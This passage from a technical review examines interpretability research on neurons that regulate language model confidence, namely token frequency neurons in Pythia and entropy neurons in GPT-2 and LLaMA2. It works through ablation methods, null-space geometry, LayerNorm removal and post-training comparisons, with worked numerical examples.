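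The log frequencies have a component along the weakly amplified directions. The calculation needs a large value along such a direction to affect the logits, but the matrix then shrinks that value by the same factor, so the component is not a side effect of the calculation. To use it, a model has to write large values to those coordinates. In Cho and colleagues' work, by contrast, almost all the directions related to token probability were among those with the most variation. Both results are compatible with a frequency signal in modern models, but Wu's suggests that the signal is spread over more than one kind of direction.

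Wu's group also decoded a vector from each model that summarized a short passage about interpreting GPT. In all three models, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly common words with little meaning. Removing the directions at both ends improved the vectors' performance by up to 14.1% on tasks such as judging whether texts are similar. These results show that models without biases still tend to favor common tokens, but not whether this tendency gets stronger when the next token is uncertain.

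*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) suggests that the pull toward frequent tokens is not limited to uncertain cases. The study examined GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 on factual prompts such as "The capital of France is". Its main experiments used GPT-2 small with 15 countries and 15 phrasings. In the last layer, attention heads added frequent tokens to the residual stream and the feed-forward block moved it toward an "average" token, which lowered the score of the correct answer. The pattern also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has no bias terms that could produce it.

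Lv and colleagues interpret this as protection against overconfidence, since a small shift toward common tokens limits the penalty for a confident wrong answer. If so, part of the frequency signal is routine hedging that the model applies even to facts it can recall. To separate this hedging from a response to uncertainty, researchers need to change the components that produce the signal and see when the predictions change, as Stolfo and colleagues did with individual neurons.

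## Token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move a model's predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs in the training text. They worked mainly with EleutherAI's Pythia 410M because its training text, The Pile, was public and they could count the tokens in it. They studied only the last layer, where ablating a neuron removes its whole contribution because no later layer can compensate.

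They found several such neurons and named them token frequency neurons. Neuron 23.417, which they describe in most detail, lowers the logits of common tokens, but on ordinary text it brings predictions closer to the unigram distribution.

### Does uncertainty bring predictions closer to word frequency?

Stolfo's group measured the entropy of Pythia's prediction at 10,000 token positions, along with the KL divergence between the unigram distribution and that prediction. The two were negatively correlated, so less confident predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution. Falling back on token frequency would produce this pattern, but so would simply flattening the prediction, because a very confident prediction has a large KL divergence from almost any broad distribution.

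A predictor with no information about frequency shows how strong this effect is. Suppose it gives some probability to one rare token and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others. If the unigram distribution has an entropy of 7.66 nats, as in larry-dial's training text, the results are:

| Probability of the top token | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from unigram (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 5.5 |
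| 50% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Same as all the others | 10.8 | 3.2 |

Stolfo and colleagues found that the divergence between the model's predictions and the unigram distribution falls as entropy rises. This correlation is compatible with a fallback but doesn't establish one, because a predictor that only flattens its predictions can produce the same correlation without ever favouring a common token. Better evidence would be that uncertain predictions are closer to the unigram distribution than flattened predictions with the same entropy, but they don't report that comparison. The ablation experiments add causal evidence by changing one neuron at a time and measuring how much of its effect depends on token frequency.

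### Isolating the frequency part of a neuron's effect

The method starts from a frequency direction, which has one entry for each token:

v(t) = log P_freq(t) − average of log P_freq over the vocabulary

where P_freq(t) is the share of token t in The Pile. For three tokens with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Their average is −1.34, so v is (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits raises common tokens and lowers rare ones. Subtracting the average makes the entries sum to zero, which removes the part that would shift every logit equally and so have no effect on the probabilities. The frequency directions in GPT-2 and larry-dial's model were vectors in the residual stream, whereas v describes a pattern of change in the logits themselves.

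Stolfo's group then compared three sets of logits for each neuron:

1. The ordinary logits, l.
2. The ablated logits, l′. They fixed the neuron at its average activation and recomputed the final normalization and the logits.
3. The corrected logits, l*. These are the ablated logits with their component along v restored to its original value:

l* = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / (v · v)] v

The expression in square brackets measures how far the ablation moved the logits along the frequency direction. Adding that multiple of v reverses this movement and leaves the rest of the change in place. Suppose v is (1, 0, −1) and the ablation changes three logits by (3, 0, 1). The component of this change along v is (1, 0, −1), so the correction leaves a change of (2, 0, 2), which raises the logits of the common token (first) and the rare token (third) equally.

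The last step compares the losses:

total effect = average of |loss with l − loss with l′|

direct effect = average of |loss with l − loss with l*|

The total effect is the average size of the change in loss when the neuron is fixed at its mean. The direct effect, which bypasses the frequency direction, is the same average with that direction held constant. The frequency-mediated share is 1 minus the direct effect divided by the total effect. If fixing the neuron changes the loss by 0.05 nats on average, but by only 0.02 nats when the frequency direction is held constant, the share is 0.6.

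Stolfo's group calculated these quantities on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. Some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M had a substantial frequency-mediated share. Ablating them also changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons, which the paper also studies. For five selected token frequency neurons, ablation had a clearly smaller effect on the loss when the frequency direction was held fixed.

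The share isn't a true proportion, because the parts of a neuron's effect can oppose each other. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.03 nats through the frequency direction and lowers it by 0.05 nats in other ways, the total effect is 0.02 and the direct effect is 0.05, so the share is −1.5. Both effects are absolute values, so a neuron can have a large effect without improving the predictions.

A neuron that only flattens predictions can also have a positive share. Common tokens tend to have higher logits, so dividing all the logits by the same number usually lowers common tokens relative to rare ones. Part of this change lies along v, and the calculation includes it because the final normalization is recomputed after each ablation. The comparison with entropy neurons helps address this problem, but repeating the correction with directions unrelated to frequency would show more clearly how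 specific the result is.

### Neuron 23.417

Neuron 23.417 is neuron 417 in layer 23, the last layer (layers are numbered from zero). Stolfo's group examined its effect at positions where the model's top choice was the correct token. Ablating the neuron tended to lower the entropy of the model's output distribution and move it further from the unigram distribution. Ablation also lowered the loss. When active, the neuron therefore made correct predictions less confident and closer to the unigram distribution, with slightly higher loss.

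The neuron's output weights have a negative projection onto the frequency direction, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which is the opposite of an ordinary fallback to common tokens.

Both findings can hold if the prediction already gives common tokens more than their share. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model gives them probabilities of about 70%, 25% and 5%. Subtracting half of a token's log frequency from its logit divides its unnormalized probability by the square root of its frequency. Applied to the unrounded probabilities, this gives 0.908, 0.454 and 0.151, which normalize to the token frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%.

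| Change to each logit | Prediction | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from unigram (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add half the log frequency | 78%, 20%, 2% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| None | 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Subtract half the log frequency | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Subtract the whole log frequency | 47%, 33%, 19% | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Suppressing common tokens raises the entropy from 0.74 to 0.90 nats and removes the prediction's divergence from the unigram distribution. More suppression raises the entropy further but makes the prediction diverge again.

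A short calculation gives the general condition. Adding a small multiple a of v to the logits changes the KL divergence by approximately

a × (average of v under the prediction − average of v under the unigram distribution)

The two averages are the mean log frequencies of tokens drawn from the model's prediction and from the corpus. If the prediction's average is higher, suppressing common tokens brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution. This is the case in the example, where the average is −0.77 under the prediction and −0.90 under the unigram distribution. If rare tokens dominated the prediction, the same suppression would increase the divergence.

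Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is biased on average toward predicting common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This is hard to reconcile with calibration, because a calibrated model's predictions, averaged over all contexts, reproduce the unigram distribution, so the difference in brackets averages to zero. The difference can still be positive in some contexts, and the neuron may act mostly in those.

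The choice of data makes this narrower explanation plausible. The published result for neuron 23.417 covers only positions where the model's top choice was correct, and models tend to predict common tokens more accurately than rare ones. These positions may therefore contain many predictions that lean toward common tokens, even if the model has no such bias overall. The token frequencies also come from The Pile, which includes code and scientific papers, while the test text comes from C4. Everyday English words may be more frequent in C4, so a model that predicts C4 correctly would appear to overuse them. Comparing the model's average predictions with token frequencies in the same C4 text would separate a real bias from this mismatch.

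The reversed sign could also come from the projection, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight even though a few common tokens receive most of the probability. A neuron could lower moderately common tokens relative to thousands of rare ones while affecting the few tokens that matter most for a given prediction differently. Listing the neuron's effect on tokens in each frequency band would settle this.

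### The opposite effect on repeated text

The effect of neuron 23.417 on confidence reversed when Stolfo's group tested it on repeated text. They built 100 sequences, each a 100-token passage followed by an exact copy, and tracked six token frequency neurons through them. In the copy, a model can often predict the next token with great confidence by repeating what followed the first time. Four of the six neurons, including 23.417, became substantially more active during the repeat.

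The group then lowered neurons to their average activation wherever they exceeded it. For three of the neurons, including 23.417, this raised the entropy more than doing the same to ten randomly chosen neurons. So on repeated text, the activity of neuron 23.417 makes predictions more confident. Removing it slightly increased the loss on tokens the model already predicted well and reduced the loss by more on tokens it predicted badly. The neuron's activity therefore has the reverse effect of hedging, which slightly worsens good predictions to avoid large losses on bad ones.

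Stolfo and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that different mechanisms balance the model's confidence at different levels. A simpler possibility is that the neuron does the same thing to the logits in both settings, but to different kinds of predictions. Adding a small multiple a of v changes the entropy by approximately

−a × (covariance of v with the log probabilities, weighted by the prediction)

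Lowering the logits of common tokens therefore flattens a prediction whose most likely tokens are common and sharpens one whose most likely token is rare. Suppose the model is copying a name, which is the rarest of the same three tokens, and gives it 70%, the most common token 20% and the other 10%. Subtracting half of each token's log frequency from its logit raises the name's probability to 83%. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.56 nats, and the divergence from the unigram distribution rises from 0.79 to 1.32. In the earlier example, the same change to the logits raised the entropy and lowered the divergence.

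This explanation predicts that the neuron raises confidence mainly where the copied token is rarer than its competitors. Sorting the repeated positions by token frequency would test this prediction. The explanation also implies that although the neuron's weights determine which logits it raises and lowers, whether this pushes the output toward the unigram distribution depends on the context.

The neuron's activation rises when text repeats, even though the model is more certain there. If the neuron simply responded to uncertainty, its activation should fall. Stolfo's group did not report how the activations of token frequency neurons vary with uncertainty on ordinary text. Their experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that the model can shift its predictions according to token frequency than that uncertainty causes it to do so.

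### GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1B and later work

Stolfo's group found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. In both models, token frequency mediated about 60% of some neurons' effect.

In Pythia 1B, ablating token frequency neurons changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger effect. The bias in GPT-2's final normalization may explain this. When a neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, the normalization shrinks the text-dependent part of the logits but leaves the bias's contribution unchanged. Since that bias stores much of GPT-2 Small's frequency information, a neuron that only adds length can move the prediction toward the unigram distribution. Removing the bias and repeating the ablations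 would test this.

Both models also contained neurons with strongly negative frequency-mediated shares. Their effect on the loss grew when the correction held the frequency direction fixed, so their effect along that direction had been partly cancelling the rest of their effect.

Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that other components probably regulate confidence too. They don't define confidence precisely, and they use entropy and distance from the unigram distribution as rough proxies. Neuron 23.417 shows that these proxies can be complicated to interpret. They also studied only next-token prediction, and suggest question answering and reasoning for future work. The results therefore don't show whether token frequency neurons affect the accuracy of a model's answers.

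The closest later studies concern rare tokens. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) applied the same mean ablation to Pythia models, including the 410M version, and measured how much each last-layer neuron affected the loss on less frequent English words. A small group, 1.7% of the neurons in one case, had much more influence than the pattern among the other neurons would predict. Some of these neurons boosted rare tokens and others suppressed them. The group's influence emerged gradually during training.

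Token frequency neurons should rank high on a test like this. If an ablation adds a small multiple a of v to the logits, the loss on the correct token t changes by approximately

−a × (v(t) − average of v under the prediction)

The difference is usually largest for rare tokens, because most predictions favour tokens that are far more common. However, a neuron can affect rare tokens for reasons largely unrelated to frequency, such as when it boosts technical terms or parts of names. Liu's group did not calculate what share of the effect was mediated by frequency, so their results are consistent with token frequency neurons but do not replicate the finding.

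The same researchers extended the work to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found that about 1% of last-layer neurons in these models had exceptional influence on rare tokens, with no comparable group for common ones. Their activations were also partly coordinated. In Pythia 2.8B, describing 95% of the variation in their activity took 72% as many independent patterns as there were neurons, compared with 89% for random groups. The difference was much smaller in the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, at 77% compared with 82%. A follow-up paper, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), found that the neurons did not form separate clusters and that attention heads did not preferentially send information to them.

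As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated token frequency neurons in a newer model. The direct evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the largest of which has about a billion parameters.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

Stolfo and colleagues note that a single neuron is not always the right thing to study, because many neurons become active on seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a model's activations with a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Several studies published in 2026 argue for studying individual neurons again.

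Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a phrase such as "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each neuron's contribution to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and matching this took at least as many sparse autoencoder features. Unlike earlier researchers who made this comparison, they measured neurons before the feed-forward block combines their outputs. Using the combined outputs required about 100 times as many units.

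This supports using neurons as building blocks, but in groups of a hundred or more. The test would also be poor at finding token frequency neurons. It measures only the difference between the logits of two forms of the same verb, and a neuron that raises or lowers both by similar amounts hardly affects that difference. A better test would measure the whole next-token distribution, for example by its divergence from the unigram distribution.

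In October 2026, Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that most neurons are understandable when studied with better tools. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

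According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the leading models' internal workings is understood.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), contains more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons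 do have several unrelated roles.

The finding that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations may not apply to neurons that regulate confidence. Such a neuron could act through small, graded changes at almost every position. It might then matter for calibration but have only a modest effect on the average loss, so a test that discards weak activations and accepts a small rise in loss could miss it.

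The number of neurons involved also depends on the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has far more of them. A small share can therefore still be too many neurons to follow one by one. This measurement doesn't test whether each neuron has a single understandable role.

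Anthropic's work is closest to the approach of Stolfo's group because it classifies neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the same contribution in both cases, though it would seem to mix unrelated subjects if judged only by the texts that activate it.

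Neuron 23.417 is similar in that its output weights are the same on ordinary and repeated text. But the same output could affect confidence differently depending on which tokens the model already gave high probability. A neuron's output alone is therefore not enough to predict whether it makes the model less confident. Descriptions based on the few tokens a neuron promotes most could also miss its role entirely, since a token frequency neuron makes small changes to thousands of logits.

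Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that individual neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Researchers may likewise be able to push predictions toward common tokens by increasing one neuron's activation, even if the model's own shift toward those tokens comes from many neurons acting together.

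The combined movement along the frequency direction is probably more useful for studying the fallback on frequent tokens than any individual neuron. Pythia 410M has several token frequency neurons, and in larry-dial's small model, thousands of neurons each contributed a little to a single frequency coordinate. A decisive experiment would remove the frequency component from the outputs of all last-layer neurons together, then check whether uncertain predictions stop shifting toward common tokens. Ablating one neuron at a time cannot answer that question, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

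## Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B

Entropy neurons can also make a language model less confident, by flattening its prediction without favouring frequent tokens. They add a large vector to the residual stream that hardly affects any logit directly. The final normalization then scales the residual stream back to its usual length, which brings the logits closer together and leaves the tokens in almost the same order. Researchers have found entropy neurons in more models than token frequency neurons and better understand how they work, but it is less clear how much a model's calibration depends on them.

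### How researchers found them

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, describe a group of neurons they noticed while building a tool to visualize GPT-2 Medium. They ran the model on 100 factual prompts that it answered correctly. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually large output weights. But passing the weights through the unembedding matrix on their own gave a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with function words at the top for at least one neuron in each layer. Katz and Belinkov called these "regularization neurons" and suggested that they add something like a constant bias, but did not ablate any of them.

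Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with the same combination of properties by looking at weight size. The models they studied were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights probably does something useful. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model but affected the logits more evenly than any other neuron. They fixed its activation at a range of values and compared the effects with those of 20 randomly chosen neurons. Higher activations made the final normalization divide by a much larger number. Entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token stayed about the same. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been too confident before the change.

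Gurnee's group named it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.89) and lowered the entropy. The group warned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value does not show that the model uses it to regulate confidence. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

### Writing where the unembedding matrix does not look

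Stolfo and colleagues worked out how a neuron with such large weights can have so little direct effect on the logits. They selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had large output weights and a low value of

LogitVar = variance over all tokens t of (w_t · w_out) / (‖w_t‖ ‖w_out‖)

where w_out is the neuron's output weights and w_t is token t's vector in the unembedding matrix. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all logits by similar amounts, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

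They then ranked 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them, as Wu's group later did for newer models. These amplification factors, the matrix's singular values, fall sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th. The matrix therefore almost erases the last dozen or so directions, which Stolfo's group calls the effective null space. It is surprising that training produces one, because logits far outnumber directions and the matrix could use every direction. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this null space.

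The normalization makes this useful. Suppose the part of the residual stream that affects the logits has a length of 3, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The two parts are perpendicular, so the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. After normalization, the useful part is therefore 3/5 of its former size, and so are the logits. For the "She was born in" example, with powers of 2 as before, the results are:

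| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Penalty if correct, before (bits) | Penalty if correct, after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 5% | 10% | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 5% | 10% | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Paris | 2 | 1.2 | 18% | 24% | 2.46 | 2.06 |
| Lima | 4 | 2.4 | 73% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Entropy rises from 1.19 to 1.65 bits. "The" and "of" still have equal probabilities, although "the" is twice as common in the text. The neuron raises the loss by 0.4 bits if the correct token is "Lima" and lowers it by 1.2 bits if the correct token is "the" or "of".

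Whether flattening the probabilities helps depends on how accurate they were. If they were calibrated, flattening them raises the average loss by 0.11 bits. If Lima was correct only half the time and the other three tokens were equally likely, flattening lowers it by 0.27 bits. An entropy neuron therefore improves predictions only if it is most active where the rest of the model is overconfident.

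The same geometry may explain why raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowers the entropy. The neuron's effect depends on what other components have already written. If they have written 4 units along an ignored direction, a neuron that writes 4 units the opposite way cancels them, which reduces the total length from 5 to 3 and makes the prediction more confident.

### Testing the route through the normalization

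To check whether the effect goes through the normalization, Stolfo's group compared each neuron's total effect on the loss with its direct effect, which they measured by holding the standard deviation at its value from before the ablation. They used the same logic in their test of token frequency neurons.

Across 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. Researchers often estimate a neuron's importance by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which would miss the indirect effect.

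In LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo's group treated the weakest 40 of 4,096 directions as the null space. They again found a distinct group of last-layer neurons that write mostly to these directions and affect the output mainly through the normalization. Ablating these neurons over 4,000 tokens changed the entropy but rarely changed the model's top prediction. The group also found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models.

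The normalization accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo's group suspects that dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, contributes to this difference. They compared two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, trained with and without dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the last ten or so. This is evidence about the null space in one small model, and it doesn't show that dropout produces more entropy neurons.

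LLaMA2 7B is a clearer example of pure flattening than GPT-2 Small. Its RMSNorm has no bias, so when entropy neurons shrink the vector, the prediction moves toward a uniform distribution. GPT-2 Small's normalization has a bias that does not shrink with the rest of the vector, so its entropy neurons probably also cause some fallback on frequent tokens.

Even without a bias, large values in the ignored directions could make common tokens slightly more or less likely, since Wu's group found part of the frequency signal in the weakly amplified directions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. Stolfo's group did not run the frequency test on LLaMA2 7B.

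### Neuron 11.2378

Neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, is one of the strongest entropy neurons that Stolfo's group found. To test its effect on ordinary text, they "clipped" it, lowering its activation to the average wherever it was higher, and compared the loss on each token with and without this change. As the table above shows, the neuron's above-average activity slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly and greatly reduced the loss where the model was confident and wrong.

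In one passage, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", to form "Mesotherapy", but the text continues differently. Neuron 11.2378 is active here, and the loss would have been higher without it. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, showed the same trade-off. Clipping it made the model more confident, which lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised it on incorrect ones.

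This is better evidence of hedging than Gurnee's group had, because it comes from the neuron's natural activity. But it does not show that the neuron distinguishes confident mistakes from confident correct answers. A randomly active neuron would produce a similar pattern, because flattening any prediction reduces the loss on surprising tokens and raises it on expected ones. Showing that the neuron is well targeted would require comparing its effect with that of the same amount of flattening applied at every position.

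### Repeated text

Such targeting might show up in copying, where a model can be very confident that a repetition will continue when it doesn't. Stolfo's group tested GPT-2 Small on 100 repeated sequences (an appendix gives the number as 500) like those they used for Pythia 410M. Both loss and entropy fell sharply when the sequences repeated.

The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially in the copy. Entropy neurons had some of the largest changes of all last-layer neurons in both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. The researchers then clipped individual neurons to their average activation from the first half of the sequence. Clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Clipping two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised it, so their activity made the model more confident.

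The 70% is the largest reduction, not the average, and it is relative to an entropy that was already low. In these artificial sequences the copy is always exact, so lower confidence in it mostly makes the model's predictions worse. The group therefore repeated the experiment on 1,000 passages of web text in which the same six tokens occurred twice. Clipping neuron 11.2378 in these passages lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

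Another neuron, 11.2870, was strongly active only at the beginning of a repetition. Caution makes most sense there, because copying becomes safer the longer a passage has matched an earlier one. For example, when "Mr." appears again after an earlier "Mr. Smith", the next word may be a different name.

Copying in transformers depends largely on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. To test whether these heads drive neuron 11.2378, Stolfo's group disabled the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small, two in layer 5 and one in layer 6. They did this by forcing each head to attend only to the first token of the text, where inactive heads usually attend.

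Disabling one of the layer 5 heads reduced the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level before the repetition. For comparison, the researchers disabled heads in the same layers that also usually attend to the first token but don't perform induction. Further experiments gave preliminary evidence that induction heads produce a general signal that copying has occurred, and that entropy neurons respond to it.

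So at least on repeated text, neuron 11.2378 becomes active when the model is unusually confident, for a reason that is sometimes wrong, rather than when it is uncertain. Token frequency neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M also becomes more active on repeated text, but there it increases the model's confidence, so neither neuron behaves like a simple detector of uncertainty.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

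If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four GPT-2 models. They worked through each model one LayerNorm at a time, replacing the standard deviation it calculates at each position with a fixed average, and trained the model further after each replacement so it could adapt. As a control, they trained another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

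The models still worked. On web text, GPT-2 Medium's loss was 2.76 without LayerNorm and 2.74 for the control. But it was more confident than the original model. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

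Baroni's group then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium, using 1,000 sequences from a filtered version of The Pile. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. In that model, the neurons still had large weights and wrote to the null space, but without LayerNorm their output no longer lowered the model's confidence.

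That last result follows almost inevitably from the arithmetic, because a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero cannot change the logits when the divisor is fixed. It confirms the mechanism that Stolfo's group described, but provides little evidence about how much these neurons contribute to calibration.

Removing LayerNorm lowered GPT-2 Medium's entropy by about 12%, nearly four times as much as ablating the three neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating three entropy neurons in the control lowered its average entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the gap between the two models' losses stayed at about 0.06. The neurons could therefore account for the difference in confidence but for almost none of the difference in loss. Baroni and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network also express uncertainty less well when their inputs are unnormalized.

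Their training method may also have contributed. To keep training stable, they penalized differences between positions in the final vector's standard deviation, but entropy neurons depend on those differences.

GPT-2 XL fits the account less well. Its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Its average entropy was 2.40 originally, 2.38 without LayerNorm and 2.36 in the control, so ordinary further training made it more confident than removing LayerNorm did. Baroni's group reports that ablating its top three entropy neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from what happened in the smaller models.

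Normalization limits confidence in GPT-2 XL in another way. It fixes the length of the final vector, which limits how extreme the logits can be on every prediction, without any special neurons. On the unfiltered Pile, the model's average loss was 2.4 with LayerNorm and 130 without. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the increase. They contained characters such as tabs that were absent from the web text used in the further training, and the loss on some tokens exceeded a million.

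### Base models and assistants

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, partly by training it on example conversations and often on human preferences. This usually changes how confident the model is. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain the change in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. In each, they picked the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights.

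The lists were nearly the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, all ten neurons matched after training on example conversations, and eight matched in the final assistant. The other three comparisons had eight or nine matches. A measure that combines weight size with LogitVar also barely changed in the shared neurons, with an average difference of under 1% of its usual value in four of the five comparisons and about 2% in Llama 2. Du's group concludes that entropy neurons cannot account for the differences in confidence.

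The evidence supports only the narrower claim that post-training hardly changes which neurons are entropy neurons or the properties of their output weights. Du's group did not measure how active the neurons were or ablate them, and post-training could change the signals that activate a neuron without changing its output weights. In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary further training left the same entropy neurons in place with similar weights, but ablating them had a noticeably smaller effect than before. Settling the question for assistants would require clipping the neurons in both the base and post-trained models and measuring how much of the difference in confidence disappears.

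### Context against stored knowledge

The link with induction heads suggests that entropy neurons might limit how much a model copies from its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the context, give the stored answer "France" or produce something else. For each fact, the group used three false answers to which the model assigned very low probability, to rule out answers it had learned in training.

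They selected neurons in the last layer with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output in the null space. In Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, this gave 12 of 8,192 neurons. They fixed the selected neurons at their average activations and counted how many answers changed from one source to another. They did the same with 100 random sets of equally many neurons. The figures for random sets are in brackets:

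| Model | All answers that changed source | "Something else" answers that became copies | Stored answers that became copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

Ablating entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating 91% to 99% of the random sets of neurons, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The effect is real but very small, since at least 99% of answers kept the same source. The changes also rarely involved a choice between context and stored knowledge. In four of the five models, most new copies replaced answers that came from neither source. Mistral 7B was the only model in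 which ablating entropy neurons turned clearly more stored answers into copies than random ablation did.

The "something else" category is also mixed, because some of its answers did use stored knowledge. When the context placed the capital of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama 3 8B answered "Burns", the correct county seat. The group counted this as coming from neither the context nor stored knowledge, because the stored answer they had recorded for the model without the false context was "Oregon".

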